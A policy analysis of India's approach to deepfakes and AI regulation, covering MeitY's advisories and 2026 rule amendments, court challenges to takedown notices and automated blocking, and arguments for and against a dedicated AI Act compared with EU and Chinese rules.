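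SFLC.in posted on X about a legal letter from someone claiming to represent the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP emerged, and questioned whether the letter was genuine. X then told the group about two removal requests, apparently from the Delhi Police. The second listed 42 links, including SFLC.in's entire account, according to Webindia123's *Delhi HC to hear SFLC's plea challenging takedown notices* (2026). The stated grounds included defamation and hate speech.

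SFLC.in argues that the requests were disproportionate and gave too little detail about any court order or complaint behind them. It also doubts that they were genuine, and asked X and the police to confirm who had sent them. If a digital-rights group with its own lawyers cannot tell whether a police notice is real, ordinary users have little chance of doing so. Forging a notice could also be an easy way to silence an opponent.

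LiveLaw wants the court to restore its reels and is also challenging mandatory automated blocking (LiveLaw, 2026). Its case may be easier to win than the Youth Congress one because it concerns two identifiable news reports and does not depend on proving that Meta's software singles out a politician. The court could order Meta to restore the reels without ruling on Rule 4(4), which would help LiveLaw but leave the system unchanged for everyone else.

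*Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that Jain's petition asks the court to rule on the validity of Rule 4(4) itself. The court postponed the December hearing because the lawyer due to argue Jain's case was unavailable. *Congress moves Delhi High Court against Meta* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports Congress's complaint that the automated rules are restricting its posts ahead of state elections. Seven states vote in 2027, and the case will not return to court until 18 January. Parties may therefore have to campaign in the first of those elections before any judge has decided whether automatic blocking is lawful.

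## Why did India regulate platforms first, and does it need an AI law?

India regulated platforms first mainly because MeitY could do it quickly, by changing existing rules without a vote in Parliament. Ministers also did not want to burden the companies developing AI. In December 2025, the government told Parliament that India did not need a general AI law, but by October 2026 Vaishnaw was promising to consult on one. A narrow Act could close some gaps, especially in the duties of AI developers and the remedies open to victims. It would do less about fakes from political parties, because the authorities have seldom enforced the directions that already apply to parties.

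### Advisories instead of rules, 2023 and 2024

After the deepfakes of film actresses in November 2023, MeitY first reminded platforms to remove deepfakes within 36 hours of a report, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY plans meeting with social media giants to address deepfake concerns*. Vaishnaw said on 18 November that the platforms had responded but needed to do much more.

He met them five days later, together with AI companies, academics and the software industry body NASSCOM. *India's Plan To Tackle Deepfake* (Rizwan, 2023) reports that he promised draft regulations within ten days and left open whether they would be a new law or amendments to existing ones. The plan was to detect deepfakes, stop them from spreading, make them easier to report and raise public awareness. Vaishnaw wanted to hold both the creator and the platform accountable, and said labels were necessary but not enough.

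He was vaguer about political parties. He mentioned a video from the recent Madhya Pradesh election in which the chief minister seemed to tell people they could vote for the opposition. But when a reporter asked whether the ministry would ask parties to commit not to misrepresent opponents with deepfakes, he replied only that anyone could raise concerns in the public consultation.

The draft did not appear within ten days. On 26 December, MeitY instead sent platforms another advisory, and the government said it would amend the rules "if and when required", according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023).

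MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024) sets out the reasoning the ministry gave the upper house of Parliament in February 2024. The IT Rules already banned misinformation and impersonation, and the ministry regarded deepfakes as another form of misinformation. Platforms that left deepfakes up risked losing safe harbour and could face prosecution under provisions such as Section 469 of the old penal code, which covered forgery intended to harm someone's reputation. On this view India needed better compliance, so in its advisory the ministry told platforms to remind users of the banned content every time they logged in. The argument was reasonable for removal, but the rules did not yet require labels, so they did not help viewers who wanted to know whether a video was synthetic.

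#### Two weeks of permission for AI models

MeitY came closest to regulating AI developers in March 2024. It was responding to a controversial answer Google's chatbot had given to questions about Modi, according to LatestLY's *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models, calls for labelling content*. The ministry's 1 March advisory required companies to get explicit permission before offering "untested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report within 15 days what they had done to comply.

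Experts warned that the requirement would stifle startups, and the ministry had not defined "untested", according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, posted on X that the requirement applied only to large platforms, which the advisory had not made clear. On 15 March MeitY withdrew the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead. It sent the new version to eight significant social media intermediaries, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024).

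The ministry was right to drop the requirement, which would have let officials decide, without any published test, which chatbots Indians could use. Both versions also asked companies to label synthetic content that might mislead people, much as the February 2026 rules now do. But advisories do not bind anyone under Indian law, so a company could wait, or comply to stay on good terms with the ministry. JSA (2024) found it unclear which legal provision MeitY had relied on and what sort of label it would accept.

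A proposal reported by Hindustan Times in August 2026 would remove that doubt by obliging intermediaries to follow MeitY's advisories. It would also let the ministry impose something like the March 2024 requirement by letter, without the consultation that normally comes before a rule.

### Why MeitY amended the old rules

MeitY published its draft amendments on 22 October 2025, almost 23 months after Vaishnaw promised them within ten days. In its explanatory note, it cited the growing misuse of synthetic media on social platforms to spread misinformation, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI-generated content amid deepfake concerns*. The public had until 6 November to comment.

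Once the ministry had chosen this route, it went from draft to final rules in 111 days, while India's data protection law took about five years to go from a first draft bill in 2018 to an Act in 2023. The ministry also did not have to design a new penalty, since platforms already feared losing safe harbour.

Regulating platforms was also practical because they are easier to find than the people who make deepfakes. The makers of the Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh clips remain unknown, but a large platform such as Instagram has staff in India whom officials can call, and it can remove a video even if the police never find the person who made it.

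The February rules are subordinate legislation and apply only to intermediaries, as the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes. MeitY can tell a platform to remove a cloned voice, but it cannot use the rules to make cloning a politician's voice a new crime, because only a legislature can create such an offence. It also cannot use them to set up an independent regulator with powers that the IT Act does not provide.

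The rules therefore apply to the makers of deepfakes only indirectly, and the police still have to charge them under older laws. During the consultation, WITNESS told MeitY that the draft was "too broad and platform-centric" for real transparency or accountability, and warned that it could lead to excessive removal of satire, art and journalism.

### The "techno-legal" approach

Vaishnaw has consistently argued that regulating AI requires both law and technology, a combination he calls "techno-legal". "The world of AI cannot be regulated simply by passing a law," he said in October 2025, shortly before MeitY released the draft, according to NDTV's *'India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon'*. "There has to be a technical solution to it."

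In practice this means pairing each legal duty with a tool for carrying it out. The law requires platforms to label synthetic videos, watermarks or detectors let platforms find them, and the government pays for research into better detectors. One government tool, FakeCheck, has a desktop version that works offline. The ministry told the Delhi High Court that it had given the tool to selected law enforcement agencies to test.

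Vaishnaw is right that a duty to label does little if nobody can tell which videos are synthetic, but the technical tools this approach depends on are still unreliable against deliberate deception. The term "techno-legal" also doesn't specify whether the legal part should be a rule or an Act. Vaishnaw made the techno-legal argument in 2025, when the government opposed a general AI law, and again in 2026, when he was proposing new regulation.

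### What the AI Governance Guidelines recommend

The government set out its case against a separate AI law in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. The committee that MeitY appointed to write them wanted existing sector regulators to oversee uses of AI, such as the central bank for lending, rather than regulate the underlying technology. One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal.

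The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", since existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of those risks. Its conclusion was conditional on the authorities enforcing those laws promptly and consistently.

The committee recommended global standards for authenticating content and a review of Indian law to address deepfakes, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The review would consider technical measures such as watermarks that trace where content came from. The committee's action plan postponed legislation without ruling it out, placing legal amendments in the medium term and new laws in the long term.

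On 19 December 2025, Jitin Prasada repeated to the upper house that India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, one covering every sector, "at this stage". The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) confirms that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

A later official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), came out on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened. It openly acknowledges weaknesses in this approach that an advocate of an AI law could also cite: nobody can enforce voluntary frameworks, the law is unclear about how developers, deployers and users share liability, and users often lack an effective way to complain. It also calls the need for a full review of the relevant laws "urgent".

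The government has since set up a group to coordinate AI policy across ministries, supported by an expert committee. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the group leaves out the central bank, the telecoms and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board. This omission is odd because the policy relies on sector regulators for enforcement.

### What the parliamentary committee wants

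Parliament's standing committee on communications and information technology, which examines MeitY's work, has pressed for stronger rules. The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the ministry's amendments and asked for better coordination between ministries. The committee said AI can help detect false news but fact-checking still needs human judgement, and it wanted the government to examine licensing for people who create AI content.

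MeitY replied that it had prepared draft amendments to give more responsibility to social media platforms and to services that let users make or alter AI content. The Week reported this on 6 August 2026, nearly six months after such amendments had taken effect, so the ministry probably wrote the reply much earlier. The amendments place duties on services rather than adopting the licensing idea, so nobody needs a licence to make a synthetic video.

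Licensing would be a poor way to protect elections. Someone who clones a candidate's voice at home to deceive voters would not apply for a licence, while party consultancies would get one easily. Independent satirists and small creators would be most exposed, since they could lose the right to work if an official disliked their videos. India would also have to decide who counts as an AI content creator when millions of people can make a clip on their phones. A register of companies that sell voice-cloning services would be easier to run and would not require the state to approve individual speakers.

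The committee's 17 subjects for 2026–27 include safety controls for AI and the regulation of synthetically generated information, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). It will also examine concerns about alleged censorship on social media. The committee can question officials and publish recommendations, but the ministry does not have to accept them.

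### The move towards a law

S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, gave the first clear sign of a change at a cybersecurity event on 3 July 2026. He said new rules under existing laws had been adequate for initial concerns such as deepfakes, but "we may need to make a new law" as other threats emerged. He gave no timetable, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026).

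Vaishnaw gave deepfakes more weight. On 8 October he said MeitY would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said they were improving so fast that people struggled to recognise them. The paper would also cover cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. He wanted industry to take "primary responsibility" for the risks.

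On 23 October he went further, saying the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports. He spoke at the annual NDTV summit, where a year earlier he had stressed the limits of legislation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain what had changed since December. By then the deadline had also slipped from "within a month" to the "coming weeks".

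The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, four weeks after the original deadline. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). That reason is believable, since the most capable models changed a great deal during 2026, but it has little to do with fake videos of politicians. If MeitY puts deepfakes in the same bill as the risks of the most advanced models, new protections for voters may have to wait until the government settles much harder questions. Even a quick consultation would be unlikely to produce an Act before the first of the 2027 state elections.

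### How the EU and China divide the work

The European Union and China both require AI companies to mark synthetic content, but India requires this of an AI service only when it counts as an intermediary.

| | India | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must label | Intermediaries, including AI services that qualify as such | AI companies mark their output, and organisations and professionals disclose deepfakes | AI services and platforms, while users must declare AI content they post |
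| What is covered | Realistic audio-visual content showing people or events | Synthetic audio, images, video and text | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Main penalty | Possible loss of safe harbour | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover | No separate scale of fines; regulators use existing laws |
| In force since | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

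Article 50 of the European AI Act requires companies that offer image or voice generators to make the output detectable by machines. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience, though a discreet notice is enough for obvious satire or fiction. A political consultancy must therefore disclose a cloned voice itself, whichever platform it uses. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes are exempt from this duty. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the requirements for high-risk AI but kept 2 August as the start date for the duty to disclose deepfakes. It gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

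India could borrow two things from this. The explicit allowance for satire would address a complaint lawyers have made about the Indian rules. A fine that rises with turnover would let a regulator punish a minor failure without threatening a platform's whole safe harbour, the loss of which is a clumsy penalty because its cost depends on who sues.

China's rules are closer to India's, since they also make platforms check what users upload. Chinese platforms label content as AI-generated if its metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected if the platform has merely found traces of AI generation. Indian platforms could adopt these three labels under the existing rules. A "suspected" label on a genuine recording of a minister would still do harm, but less than a label calling it AI-generated. China's wider system is a bad model for Indian elections,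 because the authorities that require the labels also censor political criticism.

### The case for an Act

The best reason for an Act is that the current rules do not properly cover the people who build the tools. A company that publishes a voice-cloning model for anyone to download never handles the recordings people make with it, so the company is hard to classify as an intermediary. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* acknowledge this problem and suggest updating the legal categories to describe the different companies involved in AI. Parliament could require developers who release such models in India to build in a watermark and test how easily people can remove it. This would not help with free software already in circulation, or with foreign developers who ignore Indian law, but it would apply to the commercial services that make cloning easy.

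Victims would also benefit from an Act. The February rules can get a sexual deepfake removed quickly, but victims who want compensation have to rely on older laws that Parliament wrote without deepfakes in mind. An Act could let victims directly sue the person who made the video and a company that ignored repeated complaints. It could also set a fixed minimum award, so that they would not have to prove a financial loss. A defeated candidate would gain less, because compensation would not lead to a new election.

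An Act would also have to go through Parliament. MeitY cut the removal deadline from 36 hours to three without putting that change out for public comment. Members debating a bill could have asked in how many urgent cases the old limit had been too slow, and whether political posts needed different treatment from intimate images. The governing coalition might still have passed the bill unchanged, but ministers would have had to defend the shorter limit in public.

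### The case against

Opponents of a new law can point out that much of the harmful conduct is already illegal. Delhi police opened a case and made an arrest over the edited video of Amit Shah in 2024 without any deepfake law. But there is no public sign that the Election Commission acted against the BJP's audio clips in Maharashtra, although it had told parties six months earlier to keep such material off their accounts. A new offence would not have changed that. It might make enforcement more lopsided, since the police could use it against the opposition as readily as they have used older laws.

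Cost is a weaker objection, though it matters a lot in a country that wants its own AI industry. The Guidelines advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", and a vague duty in the March 2024 advisory alarmed startups. Parliament could address most of these concerns by exempting small developers and writing precise requirements. A watermark costs far less than a government approval process, and many large AI companies already add one.

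The danger to free speech is more serious. Officials already send removal notices on very broad grounds, and most affected speakers never get a hearing. A broad AI law could add licensing, a vague crime of spreading synthetic falsehoods, or a duty to scan private messages. A government could use any of these to silence critics in the name of protecting democracy.

But an Act could also limit the powers that officials have now. It could require them to notify the person who posted the content, let an independent body reverse a wrongful removal within a day or two during a campaign, and make the government publish how many notices concern deepfakes. MeitY has had little reason to write such limits into its own rules. An Act that combined these safeguards with duties for developers and compensation for victims would be worth having. If the bill instead introduces licensing and new speech offences,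 India would do better to keep its existing laws and enforce them against every party.
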